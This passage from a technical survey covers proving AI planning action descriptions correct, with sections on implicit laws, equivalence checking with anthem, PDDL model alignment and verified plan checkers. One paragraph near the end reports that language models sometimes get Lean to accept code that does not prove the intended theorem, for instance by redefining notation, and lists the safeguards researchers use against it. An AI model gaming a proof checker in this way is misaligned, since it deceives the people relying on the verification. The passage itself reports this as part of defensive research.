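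| let "open" make ¬moving true | the lift stops, possibly between floors |

The third change preserves R but can violate P (an open door implies atFloor). The choice depends on how the real lift works.

Sometimes the author should accept the implicit law. Suppose P is the static law instead of R, and "open" is executable whenever the lift is still. If the lift were still but not at a floor, "open" would lead to a state that violates P. The algorithm therefore returns moving ∨ atFloor, which is Q, the helper property needed to prove P by induction. Adding Q to the static laws is the same step as strengthening the invariant.

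Accepting a law can affect other actions, because all actions share the static laws. If the author accepted ¬moving, "open" would pass the check, but "start", which passed before, would fail. Any change to the static laws therefore requires checking every action again.

A repair can also introduce an unintended static law. Varzinczak's *How Do I Revise My Agent's Action Theory?* describes an agent that can buy coffee with a token and then learns that it does not keep the token after buying. One could make this new effect law true by changing every state in which the agent has a token, but this would introduce the static law that the agent never has one. His method instead removes the transitions in which the agent keeps its token and leaves the states unchanged.

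### Preconditions that nobody wrote

Suppose the author repairs the lift description by weakening the executability law. The description still implies moving → [open]⊥, because R and inertia leave "open" with no next state when the lift is moving. No inexecutability law states this, so the description violates PI.

A second algorithm finds such laws by combining effect laws in the same way and looking for a clause χ that must be true after the action but that the action cannot make true. It returns φ′ ∧ ¬χ → [a]⊥, unless the static and inexecutability laws already imply it. For "open", it returns moving → [open]⊥, which the author can add to the description.

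The author should run the first algorithm before the second, because the second can miss consequences of implicit static laws. In the lift that never moves, "start" is impossible in every state, but the reason can be found only in the laws for "open".

Adding the law that the algorithm derives is not always right. In another example by Herzig and Varzinczak, drinking coffee with sugar makes a person happy and drinking coffee with salt makes a person unhappy. The algorithm derives the law that nobody can drink coffee containing both. Here the author should correct the effect laws instead.

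### A check for several action calculi

These algorithms are for dynamic logic, but the same dependencies arise in other formalisms. Thielscher, in *A Unifying Action Calculus*, defines a common language into which one can translate several of them. In this language, each action has a precondition that is both necessary and sufficient, and an effect axiom with one or more cases, which represent its possible outcomes. A description is modular in his sense if every action meets three conditions in every state that satisfies the domain constraints (his term for static laws) and the action's precondition:

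- **C1:** at least one case applies.
- **C2:** no applicable case makes the same fluent both true and false.
- **C3:** every applicable case leads to a state that satisfies the constraints.

C3 is the obligation I ∧ pre(a) → I[a] from proofs by induction, where I stands for the constraints. Proving that the actions preserve the constraints therefore also proves C3. The lift whose "open" action has no precondition fails C3.

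Thielscher proves that the three conditions rule out implicit constraints, preconditions and effects. The proof starts from any state that satisfies the constraints and builds a complete model that contains it. C1 guarantees that each executable action has an outcome, C2 that the outcome is not contradictory, and C3 that it satisfies the constraints, so the construction can continue. Every state that the constraints allow therefore occurs in some model, so the other laws cannot exclude it.

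His examples come from three calculi, including the event calculus, which places actions on a timeline, and the fluent calculus, which describes an action by the facts it adds to and removes from a state.

| Calculus | Description | What it implies | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| situation calculus | a free machine has no job; one can always remove a job, which frees its machine | no machine has two jobs | C3 |
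| event calculus | going from x to y puts a robot at y and no longer at x | x and y are different places | C2 |
| fluent calculus | a call brings one of two lifts, but the first does not serve the basement | a call from the basement brings the second lift | C3 |

In each example, the failed condition holds once the author adds the missing law. Without it, agent programs in the languages GOLOG and FLUX can make mistakes, because they save time by using the constraints only to set up their initial model of the world. They then use only the preconditions to test whether an action is possible, and only the effect axioms to update the model. After a call from the basement, such a program could place the first lift there, although the full description rules this out.

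The theorem covers only actions that do not overlap and whose effects depend only on the old state, so it excludes indirect effects. An automated theorem prover can check the conditions one action at a time, but Thielscher left for future work a tool that extracts the missing laws from failed proofs.

### Should authors write every precondition?

Many researchers consider it an advantage when static laws supply preconditions automatically. Kakas, Michael and Miller argue in *Modular-E* that otherwise the author of a description has to revise the conditions of individual actions by hand whenever they add a static law. In their example, turning the key starts a car's engine, and the author later adds that a broken car's engine cannot run. Their language lets the author add this law without rewriting the law about the key. Turning the key then no longer has to start the engine, because the car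 may be broken. If someone then observes the engine running, it follows that the car was not broken.

Herzig and Varzinczak reply that inexecutability laws have a simpler form than effect laws, so it is reasonable to expect an author to list them all. An implicit one may also indicate a mistake, as with the coffee. They do not expect the author to get the list right at the first attempt, and suggest writing down some of the laws, then running the algorithms to improve the description. In *Metatheory of actions*, a program therefore does much of the work of finding preconditions, but the author still has to review them.

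Withdrawing a formula from a description can require changing the static laws whether or not the description is modular. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) concedes that modularity can seem to make descriptions harder to change, because a modular description always requires changing the static laws, whereas in a non-modular one changing an action law may be enough. But if a non-modular description has the static law φ₁ → φ₂ and its action laws imply ¬φ₂, then ¬φ₁ follows, and withdrawing ¬φ₁ may also require changing the static law.

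Leaving laws implicit is much easier to justify for preconditions than for static laws. A derived precondition such as moving → [open]⊥ blocks one action in states that remain in the model. An implicit static law removes the states themselves, so the author can no longer prove anything meaningful about them.

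## Proving that a description agrees with a second specification

The checks so far compare a description with single properties or with its own laws. A more demanding test is to write the intended behaviour a second time, more simply or more abstractly, and prove that the two versions agree. The second version might be a readable original that someone has since rewritten for speed, or a teacher's model of a domain that students must also model. A complete second description covers every transition, so it avoids the gaps that a list of properties can leave. However, two descriptions can agree in one sense and differ in another.

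### Two lifts that agree until somebody extends them

Suppose one description of the lift has no static laws, and its "open" action has the precondition that the lift is still. A second description has the static constraint R, that the door is never open while the lift is moving, and its "open" action has no precondition. The other three actions are the same in both.

In the first description, all eight assignments are states, joined by 14 arrows. In the second, only the six that satisfy R are states. The constraint blocks "open" while the lift is moving, just as the precondition does in the first description. Both descriptions have the same ten arrows between the six states that satisfy R. In both, the lift reaches the same three states from the usual initial state, through the same five arrows.

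| Kind of agreement | What has to be the same | Do the two lifts agree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| identical transition graphs | all states and all labelled arrows | no |
| agreement on reachable states | the initial state and every arrow out of a reachable state | yes |
| bisimulation | the steps available from matching states, now and after every later step | yes |
| external equivalence | the chosen outputs, for every permitted input | yes, if permitted initial states satisfy R |
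| strong equivalence | the answer sets, whatever rules one adds to both programs | no |

Bisimulation is useful when the two versions have different states. Areces, Fervari and Mondejar (2026), in *Revisiting Ability-Based Bisimulation*, give the standard definition. A bisimulation is a relation Z between the states of two systems such that, whenever Z relates s to s′:

- the same fluents are true in s and s′;
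- for every arrow labelled a from s to some t, there is an arrow labelled a from s′ to some t′, and Z relates t to t′;
- the same holds with the two systems exchanged.

For two descriptions to agree, Z must also relate their initial states. If one description has extra fluents, the first condition can be limited to the fluents they share. Suppose a third lift also records whether it has ever moved. It has five reachable states instead of three, because it can be closed or open at a floor either before or after its first move. It is still bisimilar to the original, since the record never affects which actions are possible.

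Bisimulation is a stricter requirement than allowing the same sequences of actions. For example, suppose one lift can go to either floor 1 or floor 2 after "start", while in another, "start" leads at random to a state that allows only floor 1 or to one that allows only floor 2. Both lifts allow "start, floor 1" and "start, floor 2", but an agent can rely on reaching the floor it wants only in the first. The lifts are not bisimilar because the second has no state that allows both floors, as the first does after "start".

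Suppose we add an action "jolt", representing a slipping brake, to both original lift descriptions. It has no precondition and makes moving true. In the first description, "open, jolt" leads to a moving lift with an open door. The second has no such state, so "jolt" has no successor while the door is open. The second description therefore implies that the brake cannot slip when the door is open, though a real brake could. This one extension shows that the two descriptions are not strongly equivalent.

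Two descriptions with identical graphs can still disagree after an extension. If the author replaces the constraint R with the causal law "doorOpen is false if moving", the lift keeps the same six states and ten arrows. But when the action "jolt" is added, it closes an open door under the causal law, whereas under the constraint it is impossible while the door is open. For a finished description, agreement on reachable states is usually enough. If other people will add actions later, the author should aim for strong equivalence or repeat the comparison after every addition.

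### How anthem proves that two programs agree

The proof tool anthem checks external and strong equivalence of answer set programs. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *ANTHEM 2.0*, test it mainly on programs about such things as prime numbers and graph colouring, but one of their examples is an action description. It comes from Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple (2022), in *Locally Tight Programs*, and describes people walking between rooms:

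```
in(P,R,0)     :- in0(P,R).
in(P,R,T+1)   :- goto(P,R,T).
{in(P,R,T+1)} :- in(P,R,T), T = 0..h-1.
:- in(P,R1,T), in(P,R2,T), R1 != R2.
in_building(P,T) :- in(P,R,T).
:- not in_building(P,T), person(P), T = 0..h.
```

Here in(P,R,T) means that P is in room R at time T, and h is the number of steps. The braces in the third line permit P to stay in the same room without requiring it. The last three lines require every person to be in exactly one room, so anyone who does not go elsewhere has to stay. A second program replaces the third line with a more direct form of inertia, in which people stay where they are unless they go somewhere:

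```
go(P,T)     :- goto(P,R,T).
in(P,R,T+1) :- in(P,R,T), not go(P,T), T = 0..h-1.
```

Besides the two programs, anthem needs a user guide, which specifies the permitted inputs and the outputs to compare. For this pair it could read:

```
input: h -> integer.
input: person/1.  input: in0/2.  input: goto/3.
output: in/3.
assumption: forall P R (in0(P,R) -> person(P)).
assumption: forall P R T (goto(P,R,T) -> person(P)).
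```

The number after each slash is the number of arguments. The programs differ without the assumptions. If Alice starts in the hall but the input does not list her as a person, the first program allows her to vanish, because it requires only listed people to be in the building. The second program keeps her in the hall.

Next, anthem translates each rule into a first-order sentence. For example, q(X+1) :- p(X) becomes ∀X (p(X) → q(X+1)), with X ranging over the integers. It then forms the program's completion, which combines all the rules for a predicate into one equivalence: an atom is true exactly when some rule supports it. For the second program, in simplified form and for times before h, this gives

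in(P,R,T+1) ↔ goto(P,R,T) ∨ (in(P,R,T) ∧ ¬go(P,T)).

This has the same form as Reiter's successor state axioms. In the first program's completion, in(P,R,T+1) replaces ¬go(P,T), because the braces let in(P,R,T+1) support itself if P was in R at time T.

If A stands for the assumptions and COMP for the completion, the remaining claim is

A → (COMP[Π₁] ↔ COMP[Π₂]).

anthem splits this into smaller tasks for each direction and passes them to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover for first-order logic. Predicates that are neither input nor output, such as go and in_building, are private. Their definitions serve as extra assumptions, and anthem renames them where the two programs use the same name. If Vampire proves every task, the programs are externally equivalent.

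For the walking programs, Vampire found no proof within five minutes, even on eight processor cores. The user can help by writing a proof outline, a list of definitions and lemmas that anthem has Vampire prove first and then use. Here it was enough to add one lemma, which states that at every time N ≥ 0, anyone in a room is a person. Vampire proves it by induction. At time 0 it follows from the first assumption. Anyone in a room at time N + 1 either went there, and is a person by the second assumption, or was already there at time N.

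With this lemma, the whole proof took 37 seconds on two cores and 8 seconds on eight, not counting the time people spent finding the lemma. The proof covers any number of people, rooms and steps, whereas a bounded search would have to fix those numbers in advance.

### What anthem cannot do

Completion does not always describe a program's answer sets correctly. The rule p :- p has the completion p ↔ p, which allows p to be true, although the program's only answer set is empty. By default, anthem therefore accepts a program for external equivalence only if it is tight, meaning that no predicate depends on itself through positive conditions. Programs that describe actions typically fail this requirement because they use inertia, which makes "in" at one time depend on "in" at the time before.

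Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple proved that a weaker condition, local tightness, is enough. It applies to individual atoms instead of whole predicates, and requires that no chain of dependencies go on forever. For example, Alice's room at time 2 depends on her room at time 1, which depends on her room at time 0, where the chain ends. Nobody has developed an effective procedure for checking local tightness, so the user has to prove it by hand and then switch off anthem's tightness test. If the proof is wrong, anthem could report an equivalence that does not exist.

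Potassco's *Verification*, part of the tool's manual, describes a test for private recursion that users cannot switch off. The test rejects any program in which private predicates depend on each other in a circle, or in which a choice rule has a private predicate as its head. A fluent with inertia therefore cannot be private, so the tool cannot compare the original lift with the one that records whether it has ever moved if that record persists by inertia and is supposed to stay hidden.

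The input language is also smaller than that of common solvers. The lift program used for bounded model checking would need rewriting, because it puts bounds on a choice and uses a minus sign for false facts. *ANTHEM 2.0* has no support for aggregates such as counts and sums either. Hansen's *Formal Verification of Answer Set Programs Containing Advanced Language Constructs* reports a prototype that handles conditional literals, which can express "for every room", but leaves aggregates for later.

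When anthem prints "Failure!", at least one task remains unproved, but the programs may still be equivalent. The theorem prover Vampire may need more time, a lemma, or an assumption that the user left out because it seemed obvious. Hansen (2025), in *Relating Answer Set Programming and Many-sorted Logics for Formal Verification*, mentions two one-line programs that anthem struggled to prove equivalent. One lists the squares of the integers from 0 to n and the other lists the squares of those from −n to n, so their outputs are obviously the same. Disproving equivalence requires a permitted input for which the outputs differ, and running both programs on small inputs is a simple way to look for one.

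Anthem can check strong equivalence even when the programs are not tight. It makes two copies of each predicate, one for a candidate answer set and one for a smaller set of facts that might replace it, and uses Vampire to try to prove that both programs allow the same pairs. The original argument for this procedure contained a false claim about the translation. *On Heuer's Procedure for Verifying Strong Equivalence*, by Fandinno and Lifschitz, gives a new justification for the same algorithm.

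The second specification can be a set of first-order formulas instead of a program. In one example, a program selects sets so that every element belongs to exactly one selected set, and three formulas describe a correct selection. If the user deletes one formula, the proof of equivalence fails because the remaining two don't describe the program completely. The proof in one direction, that the program satisfies the remaining two formulas, still succeeds. A user can therefore start with a partial specification and extend it.

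### Using a planner to compare planning domains

*Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* (Coulter, Ilie and colleagues, 2022) turns the comparison of two PDDL models into a planning problem. The method renames the fluents so that the two models share none, then merges each action with its counterpart. A merged action requires both preconditions and applies both sets of effects, so a plan runs the two models side by side. For every action, the method adds two failure actions, each executable when only one of the models allows the original action. The planner's goal is to perform a failure action. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the models align.

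Given the correct lift model and the faulty one, whose "open" action has no precondition, the planner would return "start" followed by the failure action for "open", because only the faulty model allows "open" after "start".

The models must have the same objects, types, action names and parameters, and their initial states must represent the same situation. Their fluents can differ, so the method compares only which actions are possible. It therefore misses an error in a fluent that appears in no precondition. In the lift model, atFloor is such a fluent. If "arrive" no longer made atFloor true, the planner would find no difference, although "start, arrive, open" would end with the door open and atFloor false. Coulter and colleagues suggest adding an action that is executable only when the goal holds, which would expose this error if the goal is an open door at a floor.

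They used the method to grade a university assignment in which 86 groups of students modelled a hero who collects keys and unlocks corridors in a dungeon. The teaching staff recorded which analysis revealed errors:

| Analysis | Assignments with errors |
| --- | --- |
| inspecting the plans from the student's model | 11 |
| testing each model's plans on the other model | 31 |
| aligning the two models | 67 |

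One group forgot that unlocking a corridor should make "locked" false. This did not affect the plans for the assignment's problems, because none of them needed to unlock a corridor twice, but the alignment found a plan that did. When models differed, the planner usually found a plan in under a second, so Coulter and colleagues treat a timeout as a strong sign that the models align. That may be good enough for grading, but a timeout does not prove that the models align.

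Each alignment covers one set of objects and one initial state. D-VAL, by Shrinah and colleagues, tests for functional equivalence, which must hold for any set of objects. Two domains are functionally equivalent if they have the same reach set after a one-to-one renaming of predicates. The reach set contains all pairs of states (s, s′) for which some sequence of actions leads from s to s′. Adding a shortcut such as "close and start" to the lift changes its graph but not its reach set, because "close" followed by "start" already leads to the same state.

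D-VAL first uses a planner to find and remove such shortcuts. An SMT solver then looks for a renaming under which the remaining actions of the two domains match. Both steps leave the actions' parameters as variables, so D-VAL does not have to build a transition graph.

Shrinah and colleagues took 13 domains from planning competitions and altered them, for instance by adding a shortcut, deleting an action or swapping two variables. This gave 75 comparisons, and D-VAL took less than 43 seconds for each one it decided. It decided every case for the nine domains in which no two actions have similar effects. In the other four, it proved equivalence when the descriptions were equivalent but returned no result when they were not. One of these four was Elevator, where "up" and "down" both change only the lift's position.

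Three results were surprising. D-VAL found the Hiking domain equivalent to a version with one action deleted, although the deletion was expected to change what a planner could achieve. The deleted action moved a tent and a passenger by car, and three other actions could do the same in sequence. In the other two cases, the swapped variables played symmetric roles, so swapping them made no difference.

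Functional equivalence ignores action names. Swapping the names "up" and "down" in Elevator leaves the reach set unchanged, but an agent that follows the resulting plans will send a real lift the wrong way. Functional equivalence works for comparing two domains as tools for solving problems, but if an agent's action names trigger real operations, the names have to match as well.

D-VAL also requires both models to have the same number of predicates and does not accept negative preconditions, which the lift has. *Comparing planning domain models using answer set programming* proposes a measure of how different two domain models are, which is more informative than a bare "no" for an author whose versions differ in one place. *Planetarium* (2024) checks language models' problem files against reference files, but it assumes that both use the same domain, so it does not test the action descriptions.

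### A more abstract second version

The second specification can also leave out detail. Suppose a dispatcher's description of the lift has one action, "ride", and one fluent, "boarding". A refinement mapping m connects it to the detailed description by translating "boarding" into doorOpen ∧ atFloor and "ride" into the sequence "close, start, arrive, open".

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) uses m-bisimulation, a form of bisimulation adapted to such mappings. An abstract fluent must hold in an abstract situation exactly when its translation holds in the related detailed situation. Whenever an abstract action is possible, some complete execution of its translation must lead to a related situation, and every complete execution of the translation must correspond to the abstract action. The abstract description is sound if every model of the detailed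 one is m-bisimilar to some model of the abstract one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) shows that m-bisimilar models allow the same sequences of abstract actions and that the same abstract facts hold afterwards. A planner can therefore plan with "ride" and leave the four smaller steps for later.

An m-bisimulation compares only the situations before and after each abstract action. The dispatcher's description doesn't require the lift's door to be closed while the lift moves during a ride, so R still has to be proved for the detailed description.

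### When both versions contain the same mistake

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both versions rest on the same misunderstanding. Both walking programs assume that people change rooms only by walking, so they would still agree in a hospital where porters move patients in wheelchairs, though both would be wrong. Similarly, if whoever described the lift writes a second description and again forgets that a power failure can stop the lift between floors, the two descriptions may be equivalent under every definition and still both be wrong.

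Having different people write the two specifications gives only limited protection, because they can make the same error. In the course described in *Planning Tech for Planning Pedagogy* (Coulter, Ilie and colleagues, 2022), one error was so common that the teaching staff built a second reference model containing it, so that they could look for other errors in those assignments. Two groups that had made only this error could have found that their models aligned. The paper concludes that a student's model is correct if it aligns with the reference, but this holds only if the reference is itself correct.

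Experts can also repeat a mistake. Anthem's input language was designed for a solver that rounds division results towards zero, so −7/2 gives −3. Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple report that three earlier papers, from 2015, 2019 and 2020, instead defined division as rounding down, which gives −4. Lifschitz and Torsten Schaub, another of anthem's developers, co-authored all three. Comparing those definitions would not have exposed the error, because they agreed. *ANTHEM 2.0* still lists matching the solver's division as future work, so a proof about a program that divides negative numbers may be wrong about what the solver computes.

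A second version is more likely to expose a mistake if someone else writes it from the original requirements, without seeing the first, and in a different form. For example, if the first version describes the lift's four actions, the second might list the journeys that must be possible. Testing both versions on concrete cases can catch errors they share, if the expected results come from the real lift or from people who know it.

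## Proving the planning language's semantics and tools correct

All the proofs so far are about transition systems, but an author writes text. The language's semantics determines which transition system the text defines, and every parser, planner and checker has to implement that semantics. Whatever a proof relies on without proving it is called its trusted base. If the proof tool and the planner interpret the same text differently, the agent acts in a transition system that the proof doesn't cover.

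### One text, several graphs

In PDDL this can happen when an action adds and deletes the same fact. For example, nothing in the logistics action drive(t, x, y), which moves truck t from x to y, rules out drive(t, depot, depot), which both deletes and adds "t is at the depot". The result depends on how a tool treats the conflict:

| Rule | Truck after drive(t, depot, depot) |
| --- | --- |
| delete first, then add | at the depot |
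| add first, then delete | nowhere |
| contradictory effects have no result, as in causal languages | the action is impossible |

The property "every truck is always somewhere" can be proved if an action's deletions are applied before its additions, but it is false if the order is reversed. Abdulaziz and Lammich apply deletions first in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, but they write only that this "seems to be agreed upon".

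Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, mention another ambiguity, this one about types. PDDL lets an author declare that an object or an action's parameter is "either" of several types. Suppose a parameter accepts either a truck or a van, and an object is either a van or a boat. If one shared type is enough, the action is available for this object. Abdulaziz and Lammich chose the stricter reading, in which each of the object's types must fall under one of the parameter's types, so the action is not available.

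### The semantics in Isabelle

A formal semantics settles such questions by definition. The Isabelle files by Abdulaziz and Lammich define both the STRIPS part of PDDL and the language of multi-valued tasks into which the planner Fast Downward translates PDDL.

Abdulaziz and Lammich's PDDL semantics applies effects by the usual STRIPS rule. Preconditions may contain negation, and there are two ways to define when such a precondition holds. The first evaluates the formula directly, counting absent facts as false. The second checks whether the formula follows logically from the facts in the state together with the negations of all absent facts. Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that the two definitions always agree, and that for preconditions without negation or equality, the result is the same as in original STRIPS.

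In a multi-valued task, each variable has a finite list of possible values. The lift could have a variable "door" with the values open and closed, and a variable "cabin" with the values moving and atFloor. A valid state gives every variable one value from its list. If an action is executable in state s, the next state s′ is

s′(x) = v, if an effect whose conditions hold in s sets x to v;
s′(x) = s(x), otherwise.

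The central lemma is that executing an action in a valid state gives another valid state. Each variable either keeps its old value, which is allowed because the first state is valid, or gets a new one, which is allowed because the description is well-formed. By induction over the plan, every state it reaches from a valid initial state is also valid.

This is a theorem about the language, like the admissibility theorem for causal languages, but it guarantees much less. It ensures that the cabin is never both moving and at a floor, because one variable cannot have two values. It does not ensure R, that the door is never open while the lift is moving. If "open" lacks its precondition, the sequence "start, open" leads to a state where the door is open and the lift is moving, which is still valid in this sense.

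### A checker that provably implements the semantics

Abdulaziz and Lammich then wrote a program that checks plans and proved the following about it:

the checker accepts plan π for problem P ⟺ P is well-formed and π is a valid plan for P.

The mathematical definition of a valid plan is not a usable program. For example, it defines the goal as the set of all valid states that agree with the listed goal values, a set that can be enormous. The program instead compares only the final state with the listed values. The proof replaces one definition at a time with something a computer can run and shows that the result stays the same. Isabelle then translates the program into Standard ML, an ordinary programming language.

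The equivalence depends on what counts as well-formed. Abdulaziz and Lammich require every effect of an action to change a different variable, though they comment in their files that this may be too restrictive. A light switch that turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on, needs two effects on the same variable. The checker therefore rejects every problem that contains such a switch, even if the plan is valid. This is inconvenient, but it never causes the checker to accept an invalid plan.

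Abdulaziz and Koller extended the PDDL work to actions that take time. Such an action has effects at its start and end, and may have an invariant, which here means a condition that must hold while the action runs, not a property of all reachable states. For example, a lift ride might require the door to stay closed. The original definition of PDDL 2.1, by Fox and Long, turns a plan into a series of instantaneous events and tests the invariants halfway between consecutive changes. Abdulaziz and Koller found this too close to an algorithm to serve as a readable specification. Their definition only requires a sequence of states in which the right conditions hold. They prove that the two definitions accept the same plans. The exact moment of the test doesn't matter because nothing changes between consecutive events.

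Abdulaziz and Koller differ from the checker VAL on one point, the gap required between interfering events. Two events interfere if, for instance, one changes a fact that the other requires, and interfering events must not happen at the same time. VAL requires a minimum gap between them, which the user sets. If the door finishes closing at 3 seconds and the ride starts at 3.005, VAL rejects the plan when the minimum gap is 0.01 seconds. Abdulaziz and Koller accept any gap above zero, and their checker calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance for rounding errors.

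The two checkers gave the same verdict on every plan tested. Two temporal planners had produced these plans for the domains of the 2014 planning competition. The verified checker was consistently slower than VAL but never took more than a second per plan, so the slowdown hardly matters for plan checking.

### When a planner reports that there is no plan

A plan can be checked by running it, whichever planner produced it, but a planner's report that no plan exists can't be checked this way. Some proofs about action descriptions depend on such reports. If a planner searches for an unsafe plan and finds none, the description counts as safe for that goal, and if it searches for a difference between two domains and finds none, the domains count as aligned. In both cases, the conclusion would be false if the planner had missed a plan that exists.

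This does happen. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified a method that turns the question "is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a propositional formula. The formula has a variable for every fluent at every time and for every action at every step. For the lift, it would include

openₜ → ¬movingₜ (precondition)
openₜ → doorOpenₜ₊₁ (effect)
¬doorOpenₜ ∧ doorOpenₜ₊₁ → openₜ (inertia: only "open" can open the door).

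A SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and a decoder reads the plan off them. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved soundness and completeness in Isabelle. Soundness means that every plan the decoder returns is valid. Completeness means that if a plan with at most h steps exists, the formula has a solution. A negative answer can be trusted only because of completeness, which a plan checker cannot guarantee.

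The verified encoder served as a reference for testing Madagascar, a well-established planner of the same type. In at least 24 instances from variants of the Rovers and PARCPrinter domains, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution even though a plan within the given length existed, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that there was no such plan.

The verified encoder builds the whole formula in memory before writing any of it out, and it often ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory. On the logistics domain, the solver Kissat settled 810 formulas from the verified encoder and 2,017 from Madagascar. When the verified encoder did finish, Kissat solved its formulas considerably faster than Madagascar's, but the encoder itself was about ten times slower than Madagascar's encoder. The program has about 1,200 lines, and its proof has about 17,500.

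As with bounded model checking, a correct answer for length h does not settle whether longer plans exist. Ruling them out requires a proven upper bound on the length of a shortest plan, or a different kind of evidence.

### Certificates of unsolvability

An unsolvability certificate is evidence that no plan of any length exists, in a form that a separate program can check. An inductive invariant that excludes the goal is one such certificate. R is inductive and excludes the goal "door open while the lift is moving", so it is a certificate for that goal. R is tiny, but in the worst case certificates are exponentially long in the size of the problem, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers believe.

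Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, deal with actions that take time. In one of their examples, somebody has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar with one match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two, and the person has only one free hand. Two fuses are possible and three are not. Their pipeline has four stages:

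1. An unverified program replaces the parameters in the PDDL actions with concrete objects, which planning researchers call grounding.
2. A verified encoder turns the result into a network of timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks. There is one automaton for each action and one for the problem as a whole.
3. An unverified model checker, TChecker, explores the network and produces a certificate that it cannot reach the goal.
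4. A verified checker tests the certificate.

The main theorem is that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal. So if the network cannot, there is no plan. The proof needs only this direction, so the encoder can take shortcuts. For instance, if a numeric condition must hold throughout an action, the encoder tests it only at the action's start and end. The network may then reach the goal in a way that no valid plan could. This can stop the pipeline from certifying that a problem is unsolvable, but it never makes the pipeline certify a solvable problem as unsolvable.

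A bug in TChecker can't cause a false verdict either, because the last stage would reject a bad certificate. Verifying TChecker itself would have taken far more work, and Wang and Abdulaziz think verifying a solver that performs as well as the best unverified ones is most likely infeasible.

The pipeline certified 75 of 397 unsolvable problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135. Among unverified tools, nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, the better variant of the planner TAMER 112, OPTIC 106 and UPPAAL 66. The pipeline's running time can jump from one problem to the next. Two of the fuse problems took less than a second each, but the next one took 427 seconds and produced a certificate of 835 megabytes. The verified encoding usually takes a negligible part of the running time, and the rest goes into exploring the network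 and reading and checking the certificate.

A reliable "no plan" result is thus available for some problems that unverified tools can handle, but far from all. The theorem also covers only plans in which no action overlaps with another run of itself. Without this restriction, whether a plan exists can be undecidable. If a real system can run two copies of the same action at once, a problem certified as having no plan may still have one.

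The proof has about 43,000 lines. A later version of the paper added numeric fluents, which took another 15,800 lines, more than 99 per cent of them written by AI models. Isabelle checks these lines the same way it checks human-written ones, so readers don't have to trust the models' proofs, but they still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

### Plans that come with a proof

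Another approach is to attach the proof to the plan. The "proof-carrying plans" of Hill and colleagues are functions in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A judgement

{P} ⇝ {Q} | f

means that plan f leads from any state satisfying P to one satisfying Q. P and Q form the type of f, so Agda checks the proof when it checks the program's types. For the plan "pick up block a, put it on b", P might state that both blocks are on the table and clear and that the hand is empty, and Q that a is on b.

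VAL runs a plan from one complete initial state. Here P needs to list only the facts that matter, so the same proof holds however many other blocks are on the table. The logic's frame rule carries unmentioned facts through an action unchanged, but Hill and colleagues had to restrict it to single actions. Suppose one action makes a not clear and b clear, and the next makes a clear again. A summary of the two may record only that a is clear before and after. If the frame rule allowed adding "b is not clear" to both ends, the logic would prove something false, because the summary omits the change to b.

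The logic's soundness theorem has a condition similar to Lifschitz's for STRIPS operators: the code that carries out each action must change the world as the description states. If it does, a plan with the type {P} ⇝ {Q} ends in a world that satisfies Q. The only consistency the logic requires of a state is that no fact is both true and false, so it would accept the plan "open" for a moving lift if the description lacked the precondition that rules this out.

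### Programs that solve every instance

A proof-carrying plan is still a fixed sequence of actions. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, have a language model write a program that produces a plan for any instance of a domain, and then prove that the program always works. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once. The program makes him pick up every spanner he passes and use a different one for each nut. The theorem to prove in Lean is:

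for every initial state s and goal g that satisfy the instance constraints, the plan solve(s, g) is executable from s and ends in a state that satisfies g.

A conventional program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. The language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes the function "solve". Lean must accept the code, and VAL must accept the plans it produces for six small test problems. If either check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Once both checks pass, the model writes the proof, again with Lean's error messages as feedback.

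The model wrote a program that passed the tests for all 13 domains, on the first attempt for ten of them. It proved seven of these programs correct by writing out the whole proof and correcting it. For the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complex to give at once. Stein and colleagues then let it sketch a proof with unproved lemmas and prove these one by one, which gave five more proofs. Program and proof together took from 9 minutes for the Heavy domain to 54 minutes for Rovers. Only Transport remained unproved, although its program solved all the easy and medium test problems from a planning competition. Earlier automatic proofs of this kind had covered only very simple cases, such as logistics with a single vehicle.

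Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code that does not prove the intended result, for instance by redefining notation so that the theorem becomes easier to prove. Stein and colleagues therefore reject custom notation, require the theorem to appear exactly as specified, and allow no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. They then rebuild the complete code from scratch and run a standalone checker on it.

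In addition to supplying the PDDL, people wrote the instance constraints and state invariants. For Spanner, the constraints include that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and that the path has no loops. The model proved that each action preserves the invariants, such as "every nut is tightened or loose". It did not have to find a strategy, because it received pseudocode from an earlier study. Stein and colleagues had checked this pseudocode and revised it where necessary.

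The constraints need checking as carefully as the proof, because they determine which instances the theorem covers. If they were contradictory, no instance would satisfy them and any program would pass. The added invariants are also assumptions about the initial state, so one that is too strong excludes instances without warning.

Such a theorem proves that every permitted instance of the domain is solvable, but not that the goal stays reachable whatever the agent does. In the Spanner domain, a man who walks past a spanner he needs cannot go back for it. The program avoids this dead end, but another planner, or an agent that improvises, might not.

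### What is left to trust

| Result | Unverified parts, apart from the proof assistant |
| --- | --- |
| temporal plan checker (Abdulaziz and Koller) | PDDL parser |
| SAT-based planning (Abdulaziz and Kurz) | parser and Fast Downward's translator; also the SAT solver, if it finds no solution |
| unsolvability (Wang and Abdulaziz) | parser and grounding |
| generalized planning (Stein and colleagues) | translation from PDDL to Lean |

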